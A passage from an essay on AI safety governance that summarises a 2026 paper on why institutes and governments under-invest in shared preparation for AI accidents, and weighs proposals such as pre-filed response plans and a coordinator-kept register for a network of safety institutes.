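*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes the opposite argument, based on incentives. It points out that everyone benefits from preparing for AI accidents, but the burden falls on those who slow down or invest, so each participant is tempted to leave the work to others. The paper cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, they stop contributing, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. Institutes are in a similar position, because nobody knows exactly when a model becomes dangerous. The paper says that, ideally, strong institutions would verify commitments and make sure everyone reciprocated.

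On this view, a secretariat would only organise better meetings. It couldn't have made the White House withdraw its request in September 2026 or made an institute publish its results.

But the governments that would have to obey such a body would also have to create it. The United States would give up the most and has shown no interest in doing so. The paper's reply is that weaker arrangements should be judged by whether they improve on the present situation, even if they can't guarantee anything. That standard is fair as long as nobody assumes that an improvement is enough to ensure safety.

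The paper also proposes an arrangement between a discussion forum and an authority. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in advance for how they would respond to particular events. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions, and could reward good ones with benefits such as access to public computing power.

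The Network has no such rewards, but its coordinator could keep a simpler register. Each member would record whom it would warn about a dangerous model, what it would do if its score contradicted another member's, and when it would ask companies to delay foreign tests. If the American government had filed its policy honestly, the British institute would have known before September that it might have to wait, and could have planned its tests around the delay.
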